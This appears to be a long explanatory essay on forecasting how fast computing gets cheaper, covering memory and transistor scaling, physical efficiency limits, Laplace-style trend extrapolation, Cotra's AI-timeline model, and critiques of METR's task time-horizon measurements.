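On-chip memory has improved even less. Processors keep the data they need most often in SRAM, which stores each bit in a cell that usually has six transistors. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* lists the same cell area, 0.021 square microns, for TSMC's N5 and the main version of N3. It lists a smaller area, 0.0175 square microns, for N2, but TSMC's own summary, *Memory*, gives 0.021 for N2 too. By TSMC's figure, cell area did not change between 2020 and 2025.

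TSMC still fitted 10% more memory into each square millimetre of N2, reaching 38.1 megabits, mainly by shrinking the circuits around the memory cells. Cells of 0.021 square microns packed without gaps would give about 48 megabits per square millimetre, so the cells already fill about four-fifths of the space. Arranging them better can add at most another quarter to the density. Moore made a similar argument in 1975, when he saw how little empty space the newest memory chips had left.

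Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Memory*, explain why the cells are hard to shrink. Each cell stores its bit in a pair of circuits that hold each other's state, and the pair works reliably only if its transistors match closely. When transistors approach the size of atoms, small manufacturing differences spoil the match. Ordinary logic tolerates these differences better because every stage restores the signal.

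Dayo and colleagues concluded that nobody can make smaller SRAM cells any more. A year later, Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) reported that A14 would cut the cell's area by nearly 20%. If TSMC succeeds, that conclusion was wrong, but a 20% cut in eight years is still very little, since halving the area every two years would have cut it by 94%. Another way to reduce the cell's area is to stack its transistors. *A Process-Aware Hybrid Si/IGO Monolithic-3D 6T SRAM with BEOL Pass-Gates* (2026) simulates a cell with two of its six transistors up among the wiring.

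Slow progress in shrinking memory limits how much the whole chip can shrink. If memory fills a third of a chip and stays the same size while the logic around it shrinks by half, the whole chip shrinks by only a third.

### Cost per transistor and memory prices

Finished silicon no longer sells at the steady price per area that Moore described, so cost per transistor falls more slowly than density rises. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that one layout of N3E, the second and main version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, was about 56% denser than N5, while a wafer cost about 35% more. The cost per transistor therefore fell by about 13% (1.35 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 0.87). SemiAnalysis called this the weakest improvement for any major process in more than 50 years.

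N3E entered production about three and a half years after N5, so at a 13% saving over that period, the cost of a transistor would halve about every 17 years. In the historical data behind Farmer and Lafond's estimate, transistor prices halved about every 17 months. N2 is about 15% denser, so its transistors are cheaper only if its wafers cost less than about 15% more.

Energy per switch is improving faster than cost per transistor. N2 uses 30% less power than N3 at the same speed, and TSMC (2025) expects A14 to use up to 30% less than N2. Together, these two steps would halve the energy per switch in a little over five years. Efficiency has improved twice as fast as that on average since 2000, so the rest of the gain has to come from better designs.

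Progress has stalled for longer in DRAM, the cheaper memory that computers keep on separate chips. Dayo and colleagues report that its cost per byte has been flat for over a decade. Each bit needs a tall, narrow capacitor, and etching these has become so expensive that smaller cells no longer cost less. Farmer and Lafond's drift for memory chips would have made memory about 90 times cheaper over ten years, so extrapolating from that record would have missed by nearly two orders of magnitude.

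The current shortage has a different cause. WSTS attributes part of this year's jump in memory revenue to higher prices. In *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) describe customers who cannot get enough chips of any kind. They add that progress in density, power and cost has meanwhile "slowed to a crawl."

If demand raises prices while production costs stay the same, prices should fall again when new factories open or orders decline. But the cost per byte stopped falling long before the shortage, and new factories won't restart that decline. After the shortage, memory prices will probably return to near their earlier level, rather than the much lower level that the old trend would have reached by now.

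### The roadmaps to 2029 and 2041

At its April 2026 symposium, TSMC announced plans to make N2U, A13 and the other new processes with its existing extreme-ultraviolet machines rather than newer ones that cost $400 million each, about twice as much. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the gains from smaller transistors are modest, and analysts expect most of the improvement in AI chips to come from joining more chips in one package. Nvidia's Vera Rubin has two large computing chips and eight stacks of memory, and TSMC plans to be able to combine ten chips and twenty stacks by 2028.

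Joining chips saves energy because data travels a shorter distance. In Dayo and colleagues' comparison, moving a bit across a circuit board takes about 10,000 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), moving it to stacked memory in the same package takes about 2,000, and moving it within a chip takes about 5. A 16-bit calculation uses about 150 femtojoules, so fetching one 16-bit number across a circuit board takes about a thousand times as much energy as calculating with it.

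Packaging lowers the cost of computation much less. Five times as many computing chips need about five times as much silicon, and large packages are harder to make because they run hot and can bend and crack. Still, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026) reports that TSMC makes packages 5.5 times as large as the biggest area a machine can print at once, and that over 98% of them work. TSMC plans to reach 14 times that area, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*.

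imec's roadmap of May 2026 extends much further. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) give two dimensions for each generation, the distance between neighbouring gates and the height of a standard block of logic. Multiplying them gives an approximate area, and from this the density relative to N2.

| Generation | Planned year | Gate spacing, nm | Block height, nm | Density relative to N2 |
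|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

A 3.2-fold gain in 12 years is a doubling every seven years. Gate spacing hardly contributes, since it stays at about 42 nanometres from 2030 to 2036. Most of the gain comes from reducing the height of the blocks. The later generations rely on a new design called CFET, which stacks the two types of transistor in a logic circuit one on top of the other.

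Imec has already postponed some of these plans. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes an earlier edition of the roadmap, in which CFETs were due in 2028, but they are now due in the early 2030s. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until* gives 2039 for A2, the last generation, which is now due in 2041.

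CFETs also still need much more laboratory work. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports that a new way of connecting the lower transistors raised the share that survive manufacture from 45% to 85%. This is good progress, but a commercial chip needs billions of working transistors, and TSMC has built a test circuit of about a thousand.

*Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (Physics Today, 2016) reported that the last international roadmap predicted that by 2021 smaller transistors would no longer be worth the cost, and manufacturers would stack them instead. Manufacturers were still shrinking transistors in 2025. If imec's new dates hold, stacking will replace shrinking as the roadmap predicted, but about a decade later.

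### Has Moore's law ended?

People who think Moore's law is alive point to the number of transistors a buyer can get in one product. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights told Reuters that the law is changing from describing a single chip to describing several chips in a package. Samavedam's imec slides, *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, also show transistor counts following the law through 2020. PC Gamer takes imec's plans for the next 15 years as evidence that the law is "very much alive and kicking".

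Those who think Moore's law has ended, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, can point to the shrinking benefits that buyers get with extra transistors. Clock speeds no longer rise much, density takes at least three times as long to double as it once did, and the last measured saving per transistor was 13%. In *Is Moore's law dead?*, the research institute imec takes a middle position, accepting that the law may be slowing in its traditional sense but expecting other technologies to take over.

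Hutcheson is probably right about the number of transistors in a package, which TSMC's plans would keep growing quickly until at least 2028. But the evidence from N3E indicates that the two-year doubling has ended under Moore's original cost condition, the condition that matters for predicting the price of computation. Computation can still get cheaper without cheaper transistors, as recent AI chips have shown.

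### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

None of these slowdowns shows how much improvement is physically possible. One firm bound comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing a bit must release heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 kelvins) this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Before erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one. The disorder lost in the memory has to reappear somewhere else, and it does so as heat in the surroundings.

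An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so each operation uses around 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times, or 8.4 orders of magnitude above, the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Even if an operation had to erase only one bit, this kind of computing could not become nine orders of magnitude more energy-efficient at room temperature.

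Real operations erase many bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping only a 16-bit result discards up to 16 bits, even if the intermediate steps lose nothing. Ordinary circuits also lose information at nearly every step. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, and because three of the four possible inputs give 0, an output of 0 does not reveal which input produced it.

Reliable computing takes more energy than the Landauer limit. Thermal motion can flip a bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier. At the Landauer limit, that probability is one half. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each clock cycle, a barrier of 60 kT, nearly 90 times the Landauer limit, would allow about one error every three months.

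### How far present chip technology can go

Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the technology in nearly all processors today, by adding up two main uses of energy in 4-bit arithmetic.

The first is switching transistors. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each operation. That gives a minimum of 30 switches, and they allowed up to 3,000 for the control circuits that real chips need. For each switch they assumed between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. (The paper gives the Landauer limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor of ln 2, but the ranges are so wide that this hardly matters.)

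A chip's other main use of energy is charging its wires to send signals. The energy this takes depends on the wires' length, the square of the voltage, and the wires' capacitance per centimetre, which has barely changed since 2007. Ho and colleagues assumed that future wires might have between 10% and 100% of today's capacitance per centimetre, and that voltages might fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

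They then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Assuming a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, this is about 207 times the efficiency of an H100, or 2.3 orders of magnitude higher. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, so results within two standard deviations range from about 8 to 5,000 times the H100's efficiency.

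At the post-2000 pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold gain takes about 21 years. The H100 dates from 2022, so efficiency would reach the central estimate in the early 2040s, at about the time imec's roadmap ends. Part of that gain has probably already happened. If efficiency has improved at the same pace since 2022, about 1.9 orders of magnitude are left.

The central estimate is much less certain than the Landauer limit, because it rests on judgements about engineering. It resembles the 1977 forecast for optical lithography, which used a sound formula but values that were too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues also cite a 2005 estimate that put the ceiling for the technology of that time at around 10 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt. An H100 would manage about 90 billion by their rule for converting between precisions. But even if every value is as favourable as their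 ranges allow, efficiency would rise only about 45,000-fold, or 4.7 orders of magnitude.

### Comparing the room left with nine orders of magnitude

Energy efficiency also limits how far the cost of computing can fall, because chips use electricity. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for $30,000 in 2023, and that running it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip were free, the total cost would fall only 11-fold. If it also used 207 times less energy per operation, the cost per operation would fall about 2,200-fold.

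| Assumption | Possible gain over an H100 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation, central estimate for CMOS | 207-fold | 2.3 |
| Energy per operation, most favourable values for CMOS | 45,000-fold | 4.7 |
| Energy per operation, 16 bits erased at the Landauer limit | 15 million-fold | 7.2 |
| Energy per operation, one bit erased at the Landauer limit | 240 million-fold | 8.4 |
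| Cost per operation, free hardware and central estimate for CMOS | 2,200-fold | 3.3 |
| Cost per operation, free hardware and most favourable values | 480,000-fold | 5.7 |

Even if hardware were free, electricity would have to become about 450,000 times cheaper, under the central estimate, for the cost of computation to fall by nine orders of magnitude. Such a fall therefore requires a different kind of computing, however many inventions improve the present kind. A fall of two or three orders of magnitude is compatible with everything in the table, though physical possibility does not guarantee that anyone will achieve it.

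Specialised circuits reduce overhead. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of them are used for 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the 4,800 or so in a bare 16-bit multiplier. Removing the excess could save roughly an order of magnitude, but the chip could do fewer things. The 4.7 orders in the table already include this saving, because the most favourable values assume circuits with almost no overhead. Specialised circuits still erase bits, so the Landauer limit applies to them.

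Chips could get cheaper even if transistors stopped shrinking, because manufacturers could use the same factories for longer and competition could reduce the large margins on AI chips. These changes wouldn't reduce the energy a chip uses. At the 2023 prices, they could therefore make computation at most 11 times cheaper, at which point electricity would be the whole cost.

Cooling a computer lowers the Landauer limit but doesn't reduce the total energy needed once refrigeration is included. The minimum heat is proportional to temperature, so it is 75 times lower at 4 kelvins than at 300. But even an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4 kelvins, so the total energy is the same as at room temperature.

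Only reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to work out its inputs from its outputs, so it does not have to erase bits at each step. To save energy, the circuit must also recover the energy stored in its transistors and wires, which it can do by charging and discharging them slowly. The energy lost per operation then falls roughly in proportion to the speed. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because such designs are very hard to build in CMOS.

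A reversible computer that ran a thousand times more slowly to save energy would need about a thousand times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. Since hardware accounts for about 90% of the cost of running an H100, the extra circuits would make computation far more expensive at today's prices. Reversible computing could lower the cost of computation by many orders of magnitude only if manufacturing also became thousands of times cheaper.

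## Combining the trend with technical knowledge in a forecast

Physical limits allow the cost of computation to fall by another two or three orders of magnitude, but engineers and investors still have to achieve this. To predict whether they will, forecasters can use both the long record of past improvement and detailed knowledge of what is getting harder.

### What the record is worth by itself

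Laplace's rule of succession works for doublings as well as for decades. Call the unknown chance of each doubling p, and give every value of p the same weight before any data (a uniform prior). After n successes in a row, each value of p gets a weight proportional to pⁿ, because a high p makes such a run more likely. Averaging pᵏ with those weights gives the chance that the next k doublings all happen:

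(n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1)

Computation per dollar doubled about 32 times between the mid-1950s and 2003, so 30 is a reasonable round number for n.

| Further doublings | Chance after 30 doublings, uniform prior | Same, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 95% |
| 10 | 76% | 87% |
| 30 | 51% | 71% |

With the uniform prior, three more doublings are very likely, but repeating the whole record is only slightly more likely than not. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, so it suits someone who thinks that technologies tend to improve either reliably or hardly at all. The choice of prior barely affects a short forecast, but it changes the probability of 30 more doublings by 20 percentage points.

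The rule also treats doublings as exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. That is doubtful for computing, because Bloom and colleagues' main estimate is that doubling the transistor count took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The next doubling is therefore probably harder than a typical past one.

The choice of unit makes little difference to the forecast. Counting nine orders of magnitude instead of 30 doublings gives a 53% chance of nine more. The time allowed for each doubling matters more. In Nordhaus's slowest post-war decade, the cost of computation took 3.2 years to halve, so the record is unbroken only if a forecaster allows at least that long for each doubling. Ten more doublings could then take 32 years, so the 76% chance of getting them does not apply to a 20-year forecast. Since 2015, general-purpose processors have taken longer than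 3.2 years per doubling.

Knowledge of a limit should override the rule. Most people aged 90 don't reach 100, but the rule gives them a 90% chance of doing so because they have already survived 90 years. Similarly, the rule gives about even odds of another 30 doublings in the energy efficiency of computing, which the Landauer limit makes impossible for ordinary chips at room temperature.

### Which doubts should move the forecast

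Most technical doubts are less decisive than a physical limit, and odds are a convenient way to weigh them. Based on the past trend alone, the odds of ten more doublings are 31 to 10. A doubt multiplies these odds by how often such doubts arose in cases where progress continued, divided by how often they arose in cases where it stopped.

Suppose an essential invention was still missing in 95% of past cases where progress continued and in all cases where it stopped. Learning that an invention is missing today would then lower the chance of ten more doublings only from 76% to 75%. A different warning sign that was five times as common before a stop as before continued progress would lower the chance to 38%. These ratios are made up, since computing has had too few clear stops for anyone to estimate them well, but they show why two equally well-informed doubts can deserve very different weights.

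If a needed invention is missing but others could take its place, the forecast should change little. When extreme-ultraviolet lithography was late, for example, chipmakers used multiple patterning instead. The forecast should change much more if there is a physical limit that applies to every alternative, such as the leakage limit that ended Dennard scaling, which no transistor design got around.

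Inputs that cannot keep growing also deserve a lot of weight, and they help estimate when the trend might slow. Nobody knows when chip designers will run out of ideas, but semiconductor sales probably can't keep growing at their present pace for more than about five years. The trend could continue if spending grew more slowly, though probably at a slower rate.

A measured slowdown should count for most when someone can also explain it, because some slowdowns in computing have been temporary. The slow decade after 1975 came just before the fastest one in Nordhaus's series, and AI chips seemed to have stalled just before buyers switched to Blackwell. The slowdowns in clock speed growth and in the decline of DRAM cost lasted, and in both cases engineers could point to a cause that was still present.

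Transistor density now meets both conditions. At TSMC it takes at least six years to double, and engineers know why memory cells are especially hard to shrink. But slower density growth, memory cells that barely shrink and small savings per transistor are largely evidence of the same problem. A forecaster who divided the odds of ten more doublings by five for each of these three signs would cut the chance to about 2%, mostly by repeatedly counting that problem.

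### A 20-year forecast with three cases

Instead of choosing between the trend and the doubts, a forecaster can give each of several futures a weight. Suppose that someone wants to know how far the cost of computation for AI will fall over the next 20 years and settles on these cases:

| Case | Weight | Fall in cost after 20 years | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost halves every two years | 30% | 1,024-fold | 307 |
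| Cost halves every four years | 50% | 32-fold | 16 |
| Progress stops after a tenfold fall | 20% | 10-fold | 2 |

The weights are illustrative, but each case has some support. Halving every two years is slightly slower than the recent pace for AI chips, and halving every four years is close to the pace for 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs since 2015. A tenfold gain is about what buyers could get if hardware became nearly free but chips stopped becoming more energy-efficient.

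The median is a 32-fold fall, since there is a 20% chance of less and a 30% chance of more. The mean is about 325-fold, and the fastest case contributes 94% of it. A forecaster who lowered the chance of the fastest case from 30% to 20%, and raised that of the middle case by the same amount, would get a mean of 226-fold but the same median.

A buyer with one fixed calculation to pay for needs its expected cost rather than either of these figures. That cost is the weighted average of 1/1,024, 1/32 and 1/10 of today's cost, or about 1/28, and more than half of it comes from the case where progress stops. In the same three cases, a fixed budget buys on average 325 times as much computation, but a planner who used 1/325 as the expected cost of a fixed calculation would set aside far too little.

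Physical limits mainly affect how much weight to give the fastest case, in which cost falls 1,024-fold, or 3.0 orders of magnitude. If hardware were free and present chip technology reached the central estimate of its maximum efficiency, cost could fall by 3.3 orders from its 2023 level, and some of that fall has already happened. The fastest case therefore requires either a higher efficiency ceiling than the central estimate or a new kind of computing. This is a good reason not to give it most of the weight, even though it is the closest of the three cases to the latest data.

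New data should change the weights. Suppose that cost has fallen only 2.4-fold after five years, exactly on the four-year trend, and that yearly changes are as volatile as transistor prices were. This could still happen by chance if the two-year trend were true, but it would be only about 27% as likely as under the four-year trend. If the third case looks like the middle one until progress stops, the weight of the fastest case falls from 30% to about 10%.

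### Cotra's forecast of transformative AI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had to make the same judgement about computing prices over a much longer period. She wanted to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes it, had three steps:

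1. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, using six comparisons with biology. One used the computation that a person performs during childhood, and another the computation that evolution performed from the first animals with neurons to humans.
2. She weighted the six estimates and combined them into a single distribution, which gave some probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations.
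3. She forecast the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms and the willingness of large organisations to spend, which gave a date at which each amount would become affordable. The median was about 2052.

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years. It had halved every three or four years from about 2008 to 2018, and she thought this recent pace was probably more informative than older data. But the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change of hardware, so she was unwilling to project the slower pace of a single decade over the next five. Nvidia's newest chip also seemed consistent with a faster pace.

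*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* raises two objections to her forecast. The first is that a doubling time of 2.5 years is too short. The comment gives only about a 20% chance that improvement in price-performance will speed up robustly within 20 years and then keep that pace for 30 more, because it is hard to imagine hardware engineers suddenly finding a much quicker path after the slowdown of the 2010s. The second is that Cotra used single numbers for prices, algorithms and spending, so her final distribution left out her uncertainty about all three. A reader replied that including this uncertainty would make early dates more likely as well as late ones.

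So far, the evidence on prices is mixed. If prices halve every 2.5 years, performance per dollar grows by 32% a year. Epoch AI's figure for leading AI chips is 30%, and its sales data from 2023 to 2025 show 49%. The comment's prediction of a halving every three to four years means growth of 19% to 26%, which fits the 21% for 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs after 2015. Another reader suggested at the time that specialised chips and less precise numbers would make AI computation get cheaper faster than computation in general, which seems to have happened. However, these are only six years out of 50, too few to settle the matter.

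Even a large error in the price forecast would be small compared with the other uncertainties. Over 50 years, computation becomes about a million times cheaper if its price halves every 2.5 years, and about 20,000 times cheaper if it halves every 3.5 years. Those results differ by 1.7 orders of magnitude, while Cotra's estimate of the computation required spans 26. If only prices changed, and they halved every 2.5 years, it would take more than 200 years to get from the low end of that range to the high end.

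### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, argued that extrapolating computing prices cannot date the arrival of AI. He said the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. The first follows a fairly regular trend, but the second is hard to measure, and almost nothing is known about the third. Ignorance of any one of them is enough to spoil the forecast, however well the trend in computing power is known.

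Moravec's forecasts illustrate why a hardware trend alone can't predict when machines will match human intelligence. He estimated in the 1980s that a brain performs about ten trillion operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that level by about 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed it in 2002, about eight years earlier than he expected, but no machine of 2010 came close to human intelligence because the right programs were still missing.

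Cotra did not know how much computation would be needed, so her distribution covers 26 orders of magnitude. Her method also includes a forecast of how better algorithms would reduce that amount. Her defence, in effect, is that a planner needs some probability for each decade, and that an explicit wide distribution is better than an unstated guess. She described her numbers for prices, algorithms and spending as "much more tentative and unstable" than her estimates of the computation needed, and urged readers to replace them with their own.

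The disagreement is over whether comparisons with biology help estimate how much computation AI needs. If engineers can build a mind with far less computation than a brain uses, as Yudkowsky thinks, the amount needed depends on discoveries, and comparisons with the brain can't predict when those will happen. If the computation needed for training is related to what brains and evolution required, falling prices narrow down the date somewhat. In either case, the price trend alone supports only weak predictions about AI. It is a better guide to when an experiment of a given size will become affordable than to whether the experiment will work.

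The growth of AI since then has also depended more on higher spending than on falling prices. Cheaper computation accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in training computation since 2020, measured on a logarithmic scale.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. She now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In November 2026, after her colleagues there had studied how much Anthropic's AI models speed up the company's research, she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration", Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

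### The length of tasks that AI systems complete

METR publishes a series that avoids some of Yudkowsky's problem because it measures what AI systems can do, instead of how much computation they use. It compares AI systems with people on software tasks of different lengths:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR records how long it takes them.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve for how the system's success rate falls as the human time rises.
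4. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the system itself works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the 80% time horizon, which is much shorter.

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* sets the resulting chart beside Moore's law, and the two have a similar shape. The horizon doubled a little over eight times between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, rising from about 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the November 2026 update puts GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about a work week. If that means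 40 hours, the horizon has doubled just over nine times in three and a half years.

Estimates of the doubling time vary a good deal. The table shows how long a 40-hour horizon would become if it kept growing at each estimated rate for another three years, counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Horizon after three more years |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average up to 2025 | 210 days | 9 months of work |
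| 2025 only | 135 days | 6 years |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 20 years |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 100 years |

The top two figures come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last from METR (2026). After three years, the longest forecast is more than 130 times the shortest. The recent growth rates for computing prices take two decades to produce a gap half that size.

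Past extrapolations of AI abilities have tended to be too slow. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) calculated that if the trend of the previous six years continued, AI systems would carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade. At the pace in the November update, the 50% horizon would reach a month of work around the middle of 2027. A related forecast, made from data up to April 2026, was that the horizon for tasks that models solve without writing out intermediate reasoning would exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that GPT-6 Astra has probably reached 15 to 40 minutes already, though the estimate is rough because the model solved so many of the tasks.

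*METR Time Horizons*, a blog essay on the January figures, argued that the fast pace would probably be temporary. It said that companies were quickly shifting computation into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of their spending. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no clear sign of a slowdown yet.

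### Problems with the measurements

METR's estimates are least reliable for the most capable models, because a test can't measure a model well once the model solves most of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the latest pace. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

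The choice of tasks affects the slope as well. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. In March, METR (2026) explained that as models solved more of the tasks, the results were becoming more sensitive to such choices. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

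ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked at errors in the human times. Some tasks had only a few human attempts, and METR had to estimate the times for tasks that no person completed. Allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A consistent error in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but this would shift the line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether this happened.

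A deeper problem with counting doublings is that some are much easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Three of the nine doublings since GPT-4 fall in this easier range.

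### Benchmarks and real work

Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are artificial and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that its original tasks were scored automatically, involved no other agents and rarely carried a penalty for mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that success half the time is a low standard for software and is not evidence about other kinds of work.

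Results on newer tasks support part of this criticism. The November update, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to open-ended work.

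AI companies have begun to publish figures on real tasks from their own research. Naam uses these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate AI's 80% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend would predict.

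OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different levels of reliability. If success falls with task length along the usual logistic curve, OpenAI's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. Extending the same curves to shorter tasks gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. Agents became much better at long tasks that they had usually failed, but hardly more reliable on short ones. This is only a rough check, because each month's curve is based on just two points and the 80% figures lie outside their range.

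By this estimate, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is about 18 times shorter than METR's and is growing somewhat more slowly. That gap is about four doublings, which would take less than two years at the five-month pace. The 80% horizon is a bigger problem for anyone who expects AI to work unsupervised.

### Nine doublings compared with thirty

Laplace's rule gives a rough comparison between METR's record and the record of computing costs. The last column leaves out the three doublings that Fithian's analysis suggests were easy.

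| Further doublings | After 30 doublings | After 9 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 77% | 70% |
| 10 | 76% | 50% | 41% |
| 30 | 51% | 25% | 19% |

On this basis, ten more doublings of the time horizon are about as uncertain as 30 more doublings of computation per dollar. The rule's assumptions fit METR's series even less well, because the doublings were not equally difficult and the highest readings are unreliable. The series is also much younger. By the error formula for past technologies, uncertainty about the true slope becomes the main source of error once a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back. Measured from GPT-4, METR's record goes back only three and a half years.

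But ten doublings of the horizon would take three years at the latest pace, while ten doublings of computation per dollar would take 20 years even in the fastest of the three cases above. A short record can therefore support a forecast of large changes in AI, if the forecast covers only the near future. Three more doublings would take about 11 months and lengthen the horizon from a week of work to about two months.

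The inputs that drive the trend deserve more attention than the trend's past record. Spending on training has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and another ten years at that rate would multiply it by more than 250,000. If spending stopped growing and cheaper computation were the only remaining source of growth, training computation would grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold. If the time horizon depends on the logarithm of training computation and nothing else changes, its doubling time would then lengthen from 3.6 months to about 16 months.

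AI's contribution to its own development could instead speed up progress. According to Zvi, METR's study of Anthropic estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted some of the key findings, so outsiders can't fully check this. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the same acceleration. If they are right, part of the recent speed-up will last only as long as the spending does, whereas under METR's explanation progress could stay fast for some time after spending levels off.
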